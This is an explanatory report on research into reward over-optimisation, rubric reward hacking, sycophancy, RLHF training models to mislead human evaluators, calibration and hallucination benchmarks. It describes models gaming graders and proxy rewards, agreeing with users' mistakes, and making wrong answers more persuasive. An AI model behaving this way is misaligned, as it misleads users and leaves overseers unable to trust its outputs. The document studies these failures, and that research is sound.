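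Rafailov and colleagues checked whether a developer could detect the decline from ordinary training statistics. Among models of the same size, they found no discernible relationship between how accurately a model's implied rewards predicted preferences and how good its summaries were. For separate reward models, Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that prediction error on new comparisons indicates how well a model resists over-optimisation. More recent work, such as *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), measures accuracy on a fixed test separately from the quality of the resulting policy.

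### How much of the gain is length

OpenAI attributed ChatGPT's long-windedness partly to labellers' preferences and partly to over-optimisation. The summarisation experiments provide evidence that labellers prefer longer summaries and that the reward model is biased further towards length. In a test on news articles, labellers agreed with one another 66.9 per cent of the time, with the largest reward model 66.5 per cent of the time, and with a rule that always chose the longer summary 62.4 per cent of the time.

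To test their reward model for bias, Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to improve summaries with small edits. The reward model scored the edited version higher in 82.8 per cent of cases, and a separate group of people preferred it in 84.1 per cent. When the edits shortened the summary, those figures fell to 62.6 and 76.4 per cent. The reward model therefore favoured longer summaries more strongly than people did.

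The researchers also estimated how much of their method's success came from the length of its summaries. They fitted a statistical model that predicted labellers' choices from which system wrote each summary and the summaries' relative lengths, then used it to estimate the results for summaries of equal length. After this adjustment, their 6.7-billion-parameter model beat human-written summaries in roughly 65 per cent of comparisons, about 5 percentage points less than before. Length accounted for about a third of its advantage over a model trained only to imitate written summaries. Summaries had to be shorter than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words), so length could matter more for a chatbot with no such limit.

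*A Long Way to Go* (2023) extended the question to longer answers. It used three sets of preference data: human judgements of answers to general questions, votes on answers to technical questions, and conversations with automatically generated preferences. Reward scores correlated strongly with length. This correlation can't show how much of the extra length was padding, since an informative answer often needs more words.

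Rafailov and colleagues found that adding a length correction to DPO did not prevent over-optimisation. Quality still rose and then fell, and the correction may have made the decline worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on length. These results suggest that weak models can easily exploit length, but that correcting for it leaves other features that can cause over-optimisation.

### Selecting among answers after training

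Research in 2025 and 2026 confirmed that best-of-n sampling and similar methods can cause over-optimisation, but revised the idea that quality always rises first and then falls. Under the main theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, true quality can follow four patterns as optimisation increases: it may keep rising, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then rise.

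One remedy for over-optimisation is soft best-of-n, which sometimes passes over the top-scoring answer. It chooses each answer with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so a larger λ favours high scores more strongly. If two answers score 5 and 4.8, the higher-scoring one is chosen 55 per cent of the time when λ is 1 and 98 per cent of the time when λ is 20. A low λ limits the damage from an overrated answer, but it also makes less use of the scores when they are accurate.

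*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents HedgeTune, a method for finding the setting at which true quality peaks. It works for soft best-of-n, ordinary best-of-n and a variant that draws a random number of answers. HedgeTune needs some answers whose true quality is known, so a developer must first collect reliable judgements. The held-out check in *Whether or Where?* also needs these judgements, but it uses only the ranking of scores, so rescaling the scores does not affect the check.

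Results for soft selection are less encouraging in robotics. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) studied models that turn images and instructions into movements. As the number of candidate actions grew, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Soft selection among 75 candidates helped only modestly, and no single setting was best on both performance measures for every type of scoring error.

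Prompts can also be overfitted to a score. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) reports an experiment by Wahi in which a change to a prompt raised a measure of how well a model's reasoning matched the expected rationale from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent. The gain came from mimicking the expected wording, and the model's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

### Rubrics graded by AI

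A rubric divides quality into separate criteria, which might seem harder to exploit than a single overall score. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on medical and science questions, each with its own list of weighted criteria. A language-model grader decided which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

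The researchers compared two graders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B, with a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The panel's scores were not used in training. On answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83 per cent of medical judgements and 76 per cent of science judgements, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 per cent of both.

With the weaker grader, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of the grader's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected. With the weaker grader, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. With the stronger grader, it ranged from 15 to 21 per cent in medicine and from 19 to 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend.

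These percentages don't measure deliberate exploitation, because a grader that makes random mistakes will newly credit some criteria by accident at every check. Those accidents make up a larger share of the new credits once a policy stops improving. But the model trained with the weaker grader did get worse on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, whereas the model trained with the stronger grader kept improving until the end.

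Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, using the weaker grader. The share of rejected credits again started near 39 per cent and rose by about 25 percentage points. This supports Gao and colleagues' finding that a larger policy does not over-optimise more. Gao and colleagues compared two policy sizes, while the medical experiments covered three and used a different kind of reward.

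Across all four main training runs, the researchers classified 53,447 wrongly credited criteria:

- In 36 per cent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements.
- In 35 per cent, the grader credited something that the answer had only implied or had left out.
- In 29 per cent, the answer covered a related idea or the general topic but not the specific point.

The weaker grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the mix of error types was similar for both and barely changed during training. The policy therefore seems to have produced more of the kinds of answers that graders already misjudged, rather than answers that caused new kinds of error.

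The researchers also found a way to detect the peak without consulting the panel. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to follow the rubric. It closely tracked the panel's score in all four runs and reached its best value within 100 training steps of that score's peak. The training reward, by contrast, was still at or near its highest at the end of every run.

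Using a stronger grader did not fix faults in the rubrics themselves. Judges who used the rubrics still preferred the trained model, while judges asked to assess quality without a rubric preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise. The rubrics had no criteria that deducted points for faults, and many criteria rewarded answers for including particular content. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, even if some of it was wrong or unnecessary.

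*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a bias to the model of a score as quality plus noise. This bias might favour long or confident answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing rubrics before training. It also describes Rubric Dropout, which leaves out random criteria at each training step so that the policy never optimises the same rubric twice.

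### What a gold model can't show about people

With a gold model, researchers can measure over-optimisation on a scale that would be impractical with human readers. Coste and colleagues, for example, scored 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Researchers can also change the size of the proxy or the amount of data while keeping the standard of quality fixed. These experiments are therefore good evidence about which changes reduce or worsen over-optimisation.

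These experiments are weaker evidence about how far a developer can optimise before people notice a decline. Gao and colleagues' gold model always ranked the same pair of answers the same way, whereas human labellers often disagree. Coste and colleagues, and later Aouad and colleagues, added random errors to the labels. Such errors tend to cancel out as data accumulates, unlike a bias that most labellers share, such as a liking for long answers.

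The gold model may also share faults with the proxies. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all their models, and they acknowledge that correlation between reward models could limit what their results imply about real training. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate a strange answer, the gold score rises even though a person might think the answer is worse. The gold model could also underrate an unusual answer that people would like. Stiennon and colleagues' work with human readers confirms that quality can rise and then fall, but it does not confirm that the gold score peaks at the point where people would judge quality to be highest.

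Mahmoud and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing their panel with human graders. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100 on a measure of agreement, similar to the agreement between human graders on comparable benchmarks. This supports the panel's judgements about whether an answer meets a criterion, a narrower question than whether the answer is good.

Gao and colleagues also distinguish errors in predicting labels from errors in the labels themselves, and they studied only the first kind. As an example of the second, they mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't. The human labels rewarded the appearance of success, so even a reward model that predicted them perfectly would have learned the wrong goal. An experiment with a gold model can't detect this failure, because it uses the gold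 model's scores as the measure of what is good.

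## Experiments on whether human feedback makes models truthful or merely convincing

Labellers who spot a false statement can mark the answer down, and training then makes such statements less likely. If they miss it, training may reward the answer for being clear, detailed or confident. Human feedback could therefore make a model more truthful on some questions and only more convincing on others, and experiments have found both effects.

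### Gains in truthfulness

Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions about common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Language models trained for the purpose scored each answer on whether it was true, and on whether it was both true and informative. A reply such as "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table gives the results for models with 175 billion parameters.

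| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28.4% | 25.1% |
| Trained only to imitate written examples | 51.5% | 27.1% |
| RLHF without extra pretraining text | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| InstructGPT (RLHF with extra pretraining text) | 71.2% | 68.9% |

Imitation training nearly doubled the share of true answers, but almost all of the gain came from uninformative answers. The models trained with RLHF gave true answers that were also informative. We would not expect this result if labellers had rewarded only a pleasing style.

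The size of the gain is less certain. When scored by automatic judges, InstructGPT gave true and informative answers nearly three times as often as GPT-3, but Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement that human evaluators found as small, though significant. The 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The results also depended on the wording of the prompt. When the researchers added an instruction to research each answer carefully and to decline unless completely certain, the largest InstructGPT's share of true answers fell to 61.0 per cent, while GPT-3's rose to 43.8 per cent.

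InstructGPT also invented material about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising. Labellers' feedback should work best on these tasks, because they can check a summary against the text in front of them. The result pools models of different sizes and depends on labellers noticing the inventions.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the pretrained GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI had not checked the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model scored 73.7 per cent before RLHF and 74.0 per cent after. RLHF therefore seems to have made GPT-4 less likely to repeat popular falsehoods, but not more knowledgeable.

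Despite these gains, InstructGPT sometimes accepted a question's false premise. When Ouyang and colleagues asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories and attributed one to "some experts". The researchers suspected that the training data contained few such questions, so labellers had rarely had a chance to penalise answers like this.

### Reading GPT-4's calibration plots

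The best-known evidence that this training does harm is a pair of plots of GPT-4's calibration. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark that covers 57 subjects, and recorded the probability it assigned to each of the four options. It then grouped the options by probability and plotted the share of each group that was correct. If a model is perfectly calibrated, options given a 30 per cent probability are correct 30 per cent of the time, and all the points lie on a diagonal line. The pretrained model's points lay close to this line. After post-training, which is all the training that follows pretraining, calibration was significantly worse.

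A model can lose calibration without making more mistakes. Suppose two models each answer 70 of the same 100 questions correctly. The calibrated model gives each of its answers a probability of 70 per cent, while the overconfident one gives each of its answers 95 per cent. If a developer made both models abstain whenever that probability was below 90 per cent, the calibrated model would answer none of the questions and the overconfident one would answer all 100, including the 30 it gets wrong.

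The plots also show the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see. Calibration of these probabilities doesn't determine whether the model's wording expresses doubt, so a well-calibrated model can still state a doubtful answer without hedging.

Some of the damage to calibration may be easy to undo. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports a quick experiment on an RLHF model that at first looked very badly calibrated. The researchers adjusted its temperature, which means dividing the logarithms of its probabilities by a constant and rescaling the results to add up to 1. With a constant of 2.5, an option at 95 per cent whose rivals are at 3, 1 and 1 per cent drops to about 64 per cent. The options stay in the same order, so the model still chooses the same answer. This single setting largely fixed calibration on several tests, which suggests that RLHF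 had exaggerated the model's confidence but had not destroyed the information behind it. The researchers warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that this method can't repair.

RLHF may not be the stage that damages calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that training on examples of instructions and answers damaged calibration significantly, but RLHF afterwards made little difference. OpenAI's plots compare GPT-4 only before and after the whole post-training process, so they don't show which stage reduced its calibration.

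*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still states that instruction training and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves, but it cites the 2023 report on GPT-4 as evidence. It also cites a newer finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when it is presented as a user's. Part of the overconfidence may therefore come from the chat format.

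### Imitating facts the model never learned

In 2022, OpenAI also attributed ChatGPT's errors to imitation, because training a model to copy answers it has no basis for may teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) with PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained.

The researchers first had to find out which facts the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of example questions, and for each set took its most likely answer and 16 random samples. If all 170 answers were wrong, they classed the fact as unknown. About 36 per cent of the facts were unknown, including the location of Benedict (Hubbard County). They then trained copies of the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts, keeping the number of examples constant, and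 tested them on other questions.

The table gives the accuracy of copies trained on only one class of fact. The "best point" is where accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the training examples. A fact is "firmly known" if the original model's most likely answer was always right, and "partly known" if that answer was right with only some sets of examples.

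| Training facts | All test questions, best point | All test questions, 50 passes | Firmly known test facts, best point | Firmly known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Partly known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model got 44 per cent of the firmly known test facts wrong. Fifty passes through known facts did almost no harm, so long training alone did not cause the errors. Training on partly known facts helped most, perhaps because it gave the model practice at retrieving what it had only half learned.

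The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When its accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known facts in a mixed training set but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown facts from the set made almost no difference to that peak. Accuracy fell only as the model learned the unknown facts. In a regression, learning a training set made up entirely of unknown facts lowered accuracy by 8.3 percentage points. This implies a loss of about 4.2 points for a set that was half unknown, which matches the measured fall from 43.0 per cent at the peak to 38.8 per cent after 50 passes through the training data.

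Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that the training set did not include. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had learned, in general, to give answers it had no basis for. Another explanation is that newly learned facts affect answers to unrelated questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Sun and colleagues, who found that after a model learns a name as an answer, it becomes more likely to produce that name even in irrelevant contexts.

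Changing the answers that the model imitates reduces the problem. Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answer to every unknown question in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". At its best point in training, the resulting model answered 58.7 per cent of test questions and got 61.8 per cent of those right. Over the whole test, it got about 36 per cent right and 22 per cent wrong, and left the rest unanswered. The copy trained on the original answers got more right (43 per cent) but also more than twice as many wrong (57 per cent). After 50 passes through the training set, the model trained to say "I don't know" was still right on 61.8 per cent of the questions it answered.

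These results come from a single model trained only to answer short factual questions. The ordinary copies also had no way to abstain, so the researchers used every loss of accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination. Several other groups have reached compatible results by different methods. Ghosal and colleagues found that models became more factual when trained on well-known facts than on obscure ones, and Lin and colleagues found that training on text written with the help of a search system made a model less factual. Kang and colleagues found that a model's replies to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was trained to give to questions it did not know, which would explain why "I don't know" carried over so well. Meta addressed the problem in its Llama 3 models by matching their training examples to what the models already knew.

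It is not clear how much this affected InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues made only two passes through the written examples before RLHF, so their final models may have learned few new facts at that stage. They made 16 passes for the models trained by imitation alone because labellers preferred the results, even though by one standard measure those models had begun to overfit after one pass. The number of passes that does harm will vary with the model and data, but human preferences here favoured the kind of longer training that Gekhman and colleagues found risky.

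### Persuasive agreement

Labellers' rankings matter more directly in the next stage. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examines whether people and reward models prefer a correct answer to a persuasive one that agrees with a user's mistake.

The researchers collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. Each prompt had three replies: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that argued for the user's view. To make the sycophantic reply as persuasive as possible, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

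The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 preferred the sycophantic reply to the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. This figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the bare correction gave no reasons and the reward model may have favoured detail. The reward model usually preferred the explained correction to the sycophantic reply. But for the hardest of eight groups of misconceptions, those Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, it still preferred the sycophantic reply 45 per cent of the time.

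The researchers then showed crowdworkers the sycophantic reply and the correction with its explanation. Five people judged each pair, without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The judges were not the users who held the mistaken beliefs, so the experiment measured how well people can tell a good argument from a bad one rather than whether they like being agreed with.

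Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's data on helpfulness. GPT-4 compared each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more empathetic, and a statistical model used these features to predict which answer the labeller had chosen. This model predicted the choice correctly 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Labellers also favoured truthful answers.

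A modest preference for sycophancy in the data does not always make a model more sycophantic. Best-of-n sampling with the Claude 2 reward model, with n up to 32, made the model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to praise work that the user said they liked. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning, so earlier training must have contributed.

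The reward model was also poor at removing sycophancy. The researchers instructed a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each of the hardest misconceptions and selected the reply that the reward model scored highest. About 75 per cent of the selected replies still agreed with the user. Selecting replies with a perfect judge of truthfulness would have reduced this to about 25 per cent.

### Confident wording

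People can also mistake confidence for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate the overall quality of 900 texts and another group mark whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models.

Refusing to answer lowered a text's rating the most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of the source material lowered it much less. Workers also agreed least about factual errors, with an agreement score of 0.64, compared with 0.94 for refusals (1 would be complete agreement). They can spot a refusal at a glance but have to look up a doubtful fact.

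In another experiment, the researchers gave models hidden instructions to write either assertively or cautiously. They collected ratings of 1,500 texts and checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, especially in assertive texts. The researchers found fewer factual errors in cautious texts than in texts written without such instructions, but crowdworkers reported more, so feedback like theirs would penalise a model for becoming more accurate.

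The researchers acknowledge that their own checks were not fully independent, because they knew what they were testing. They found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how highly people rated it. This could mean that assertiveness improves ratings or that good texts seem more assertive. Their evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive is weaker. It rests mainly on Llama 2 13B Chat, which sounded more assertive than other models with similarly rated texts, but that model differed from the others in many ways besides its use of RLHF.

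Instructions to labellers can also make a model less assertive. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labellers to reward humility, and the model sometimes hedged when the answer was obvious. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study chose their own criteria for overall quality, so labellers with detailed guidelines may not share their preference for assertive texts.

### Approval without correctness

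*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied the effects of training a model on human judgements, using question answering and programming tasks. The researchers had an answer key or a set of tests, but the human evaluators had to judge the answers for themselves. After RLHF, the evaluators approved of the model's answers more often, although the answers were not correct more often. Their false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, also rose.

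Suppose 50 of a model's 100 answers are wrong and evaluators accept 20 of the wrong ones. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive and evaluators accept 30, the false-positive rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent. Approval also rises, by 10 percentage points, so a developer who looked only at approval would conclude that the model had improved.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for a correct answer or a program that passed every test. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the question-answering task, the model was not rewarded for explaining itself well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and evaluators tended to say they were unsure. Some of the approval that RLHF earns may therefore come from clear explanations, which are useful when the answer is right, but evaluators could not reliably tell when it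 was wrong.

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, looked for a way to avoid such errors in models that answer questions about images. They assembled 2,728 examples and separated errors that people readily notice from those they struggle to notice. During reinforcement learning, they penalised a wrong answer more heavily if people had been bad at checking answers to that question. Across three models, this raised accuracy on the hard-to-check questions by 5.8 to 9.7 percentage points compared with rewarding accuracy alone. Developers can use this method only for training questions whose answers they already know.

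### Sycophancy in newer models

The experiments by Sharma and colleagues and Hosking and colleagues used models from 2023 or earlier. When Sharma and colleagues replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" to correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. When they suggested a wrong answer, even while saying they were unsure, accuracy fell by up to 27 per cent for Llama 2 and changed least for GPT-4.

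*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, at stages from pretraining to release. The habit of dropping a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from the pretrained models but appeared in every version with later training. Some of these versions came from the imitation stage, so preference data may reinforce the habit without being needed to create it.

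Giving way to a user's objection is sometimes sensible, because the user may have information that the model lacks. A sensible model would give up weakly held answers more readily than firmly held ones. But when the objection named an alternative answer, most of the later models in Yao and colleagues' study gave up both kinds equally often.

These findings do not establish how sycophancy affects users. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identify five ways researchers measure sycophancy and object that the research does not examine how people perceive the answers. A reply that counts as sycophantic on a benchmark might strike a user as polite, or as useless flattery.

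Researchers have begun to study how sycophancy affects users, a question that became more pressing after OpenAI withdrew a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) cites work by Myra Cheng and colleagues with its conclusion in the title, "Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence". If people become less willing to consider others and rely more on the chatbot, the harm goes beyond believing a false statement. But people don't always do what they say they will, so intentions are weaker evidence than behaviour.

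### Rewards for correct answers

Verifiable rewards avoid labellers' mistakes by checking answers automatically. They make correct final answers more likely, but whether they reduce hallucination depends on what the check covers.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models trained with rewards for the final outcome tended to make more false statements in the reasoning they write before answering. Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, attribute this to rewards that provide little supervision of the intermediate steps. A model that reaches the right answer through an invented fact gets the same reward as one that reasons correctly, so training can reinforce the invention.

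Both papers also propose rewarding the reasoning steps. In "Reasoning Models Hallucinate More", an automatic checker decides whether the available evidence supports each sentence of the reasoning. FaithRL penalises unsupported steps but still gives credit for valid ones when the final answer is wrong. Gui and colleagues report that their method consistently reduced hallucination across several models and benchmarks without making answers less accurate. *KnowRL* (2025) also adds a factual check to the reward, to teach models where their knowledge ends. All these methods need reliable evidence to check against, so they help less with obscure topics, where models most often have to guess.

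Verifiable rewards can also discourage models from abstaining. A common training method, group relative policy optimisation, generates several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. For example, a model might produce one right answer, seven wrong ones and two replies of "I don't know". The table shows each reply's score relative to the average under two marking schemes.

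| Reply | Right earns 1, everything else 0 | Right earns 1, "I don't know" 0, wrong −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right (1 reply) | +0.9 | +1.6 |
| Wrong (7 replies) | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| "I don't know" (2 replies) | −0.1 | +0.6 |

Without a penalty for wrong answers, training discourages "I don't know" exactly as much as a wrong answer, and strongly reinforces a lucky guess. With a penalty, it also reinforces abstention. If none of the ten replies were right, the scheme without a penalty would give them all the same score, so the model would learn nothing from the question and would not be discouraged from guessing.

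### Rewards for abstaining and for stating confidence

Penalising wrong answers is the simplest way to make abstention worthwhile during training, but the penalty is hard to time. Early on, a model may solve only a fifth of a set of hard problems. With a penalty of 1, it would then score better by abstaining on all of them, but if it stops trying, it never earns the rewards that would teach it to solve them. If the developer waits until the model is more capable, the model may already have learned to guess. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) examines the related problem of predicting when verifiable rewards will teach a model to bluff, and cites several recent methods that reward abstention or set explicit confidence targets.

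Another approach is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for being accurate about that as well. Let c be the stated confidence, between 0 and 1, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. One suitable reward is:

reward = y − (c − y)²

If the model has a 70 per cent chance of being right and says so, its average reward is 0.49. Claiming to be certain would give 0.40 and claiming 50 per cent would give 0.45, so the honest figure gives the highest reward. An honest model with a probability p of being right receives p² on average, so it also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the first y in the formula, a model could get the maximum reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of zero.

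The mathematics guarantees only that honesty is the best strategy during training. A model could still fail to learn that strategy, or learn it for factual questions and remain overconfident elsewhere. The formula also doesn't work when nobody can determine y. In "Rewarding Doubt", a 2026 conference paper cited in *Closing the Reflection Gap* (2026), Bani-Harouni and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to express calibrated confidence. Unlike simple abstention, a stated confidence lets users apply their own thresholds.

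## Measured error rates of current models

A published "hallucination rate" can be wrong answers as a share of all the questions in a test, of the questions the model tried to answer, or of the questions it failed to answer correctly. For longer answers, it can be the share of individual claims that are false or the share of answers that contain at least one mistake. These rates can differ by a factor of two or more for the same model on the same test.

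### One set of answers, several rates

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, gave it the questions in AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. GPT-5.5 answered 57 per cent of them correctly, the highest share on the company's list at the time, and had a net score of 20. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so GPT-5.5 must have answered about 37 per cent of all the questions wrongly and left about 6 per cent unanswered.

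Artificial Analysis defines its hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct. For GPT-5.5 that is 37 out of 43, or 86 per cent. When GPT-5.5 failed to give the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining. The rate is not the share of all questions that it answered wrongly.

The table compares GPT-5.5 with o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the two models that Kalai and colleagues used to show how marking by accuracy rewards guessing.

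| Model and test | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong, as a share of answers given | Wrong, as a share of everything not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AA-Omniscience | 57% | 37% | 6% | 39% | 86% |
| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 21% | 77% | 3% | 79% | 97% |
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 16% | 21% | 63% | 57% | 25% |

Someone who has just received an answer needs the fifth column, which gives the chance that the answer is wrong. A company that wants to know how many mistakes its customers will see needs the share of all questions answered wrongly. GPT-5-mini does well in the last column, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

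The hallucination rate in the last column can also rise when a model improves. Suppose GPT-5.5 learned the answers to the 6 per cent of questions it had declined, and nothing else changed. It would make as many mistakes as before, but its hallucination rate would rise from 86 to 100 per cent.

Gemini 3 Pro had an overall accuracy of 68.8 per cent on FACTS, a set of tests from Google. It failed to give a right answer in the other 31.2 per cent of cases, but some of those failures may have been refusals rather than factual errors. *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, an article by the journalism group Hacks/Hackers, concludes from this score that the model gets facts wrong roughly a third of the time, which the score alone doesn't show.

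The error rate per claim is lower than the error rate per answer, unless each answer makes only one claim. If 1 per cent of a model's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, an answer with 10 claims has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a mistake, and an answer with 50 claims has about a 39 per cent chance. Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers these figures, but quoting only the rate per claim still makes long answers seem less likely to contain a mistake than they are.

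### Recall without search

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The questions come from authoritative academic and industry sources. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, all but three of the models it tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score.

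Models have improved a good deal since then. After GPT-5.5's release, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best net score on the same test, at 33. Once Artificial Analysis had added GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, Astra led with 44. Over the same months, the highest accuracy rose from 57 per cent to Claude Fable 5.1's 67 per cent.

Astra answered 21 per cent of the questions wrongly. It was not among the top three models for accuracy, and the third got 65 per cent of the questions right. Astra therefore got at most about 65 per cent right, so its hallucination rate was at most about 60 per cent. GPT-5.5 answered 37 per cent of the questions wrongly and had a hallucination rate of 86 per cent. Some of this improvement may come from a change in marking. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the language models that grade its tests, and reported that scores rose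 slightly as a result.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company dropped questions that had become too easy to show differences between models, along with 600 it had already published, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, so a lower score does not mean that a model has got worse since the previous version. Models answer each question once, without search or other tools, and GPT-5.6 Luna grades the answers.

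Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed the results below at the start of November 2026. The company's text gives only the top three models on each measure, so some of the figures are calculated from its net scores.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly answered | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
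| Gemini 4 Argon | about half or less | 2–4% | about half or more | 4% |

The row for Argon follows from its absence from the top three by net score. The third-placed model scored 46, so Argon scored 46 or less. With a hallucination rate of 4 per cent, it must have answered no more than about 49 per cent of the questions correctly.

Argon's 4 per cent error rate is the lowest on the list, but Argon also gives fewer right answers than Carbon or Fable. Over 100 questions, Carbon gives about 9 fewer right answers than Fable and 17 fewer wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point, Carbon scores higher than Fable when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point. Argon gives at least 10 fewer right answers than Carbon and only 2 or 3 fewer wrong ones, so it scores higher than Carbon only if a wrong answer loses roughly 4 points or more. That penalty suits someone who wants an answer only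 when the model is at least 80 per cent sure. This may be reasonable for a drug dose, but Carbon or Fable would be better for settling a casual argument.

These models also differ in what they know, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of caution, but it does show why hallucination rate alone is a poor way to rank models. On the older version of the test, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate in September 2026, at 1 per cent.

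The company's overall ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, gives accuracy a weight of 10 per cent and the hallucination rate a weight of 5 per cent. At least one widely watched ranking therefore gives models some credit for abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues had asked.

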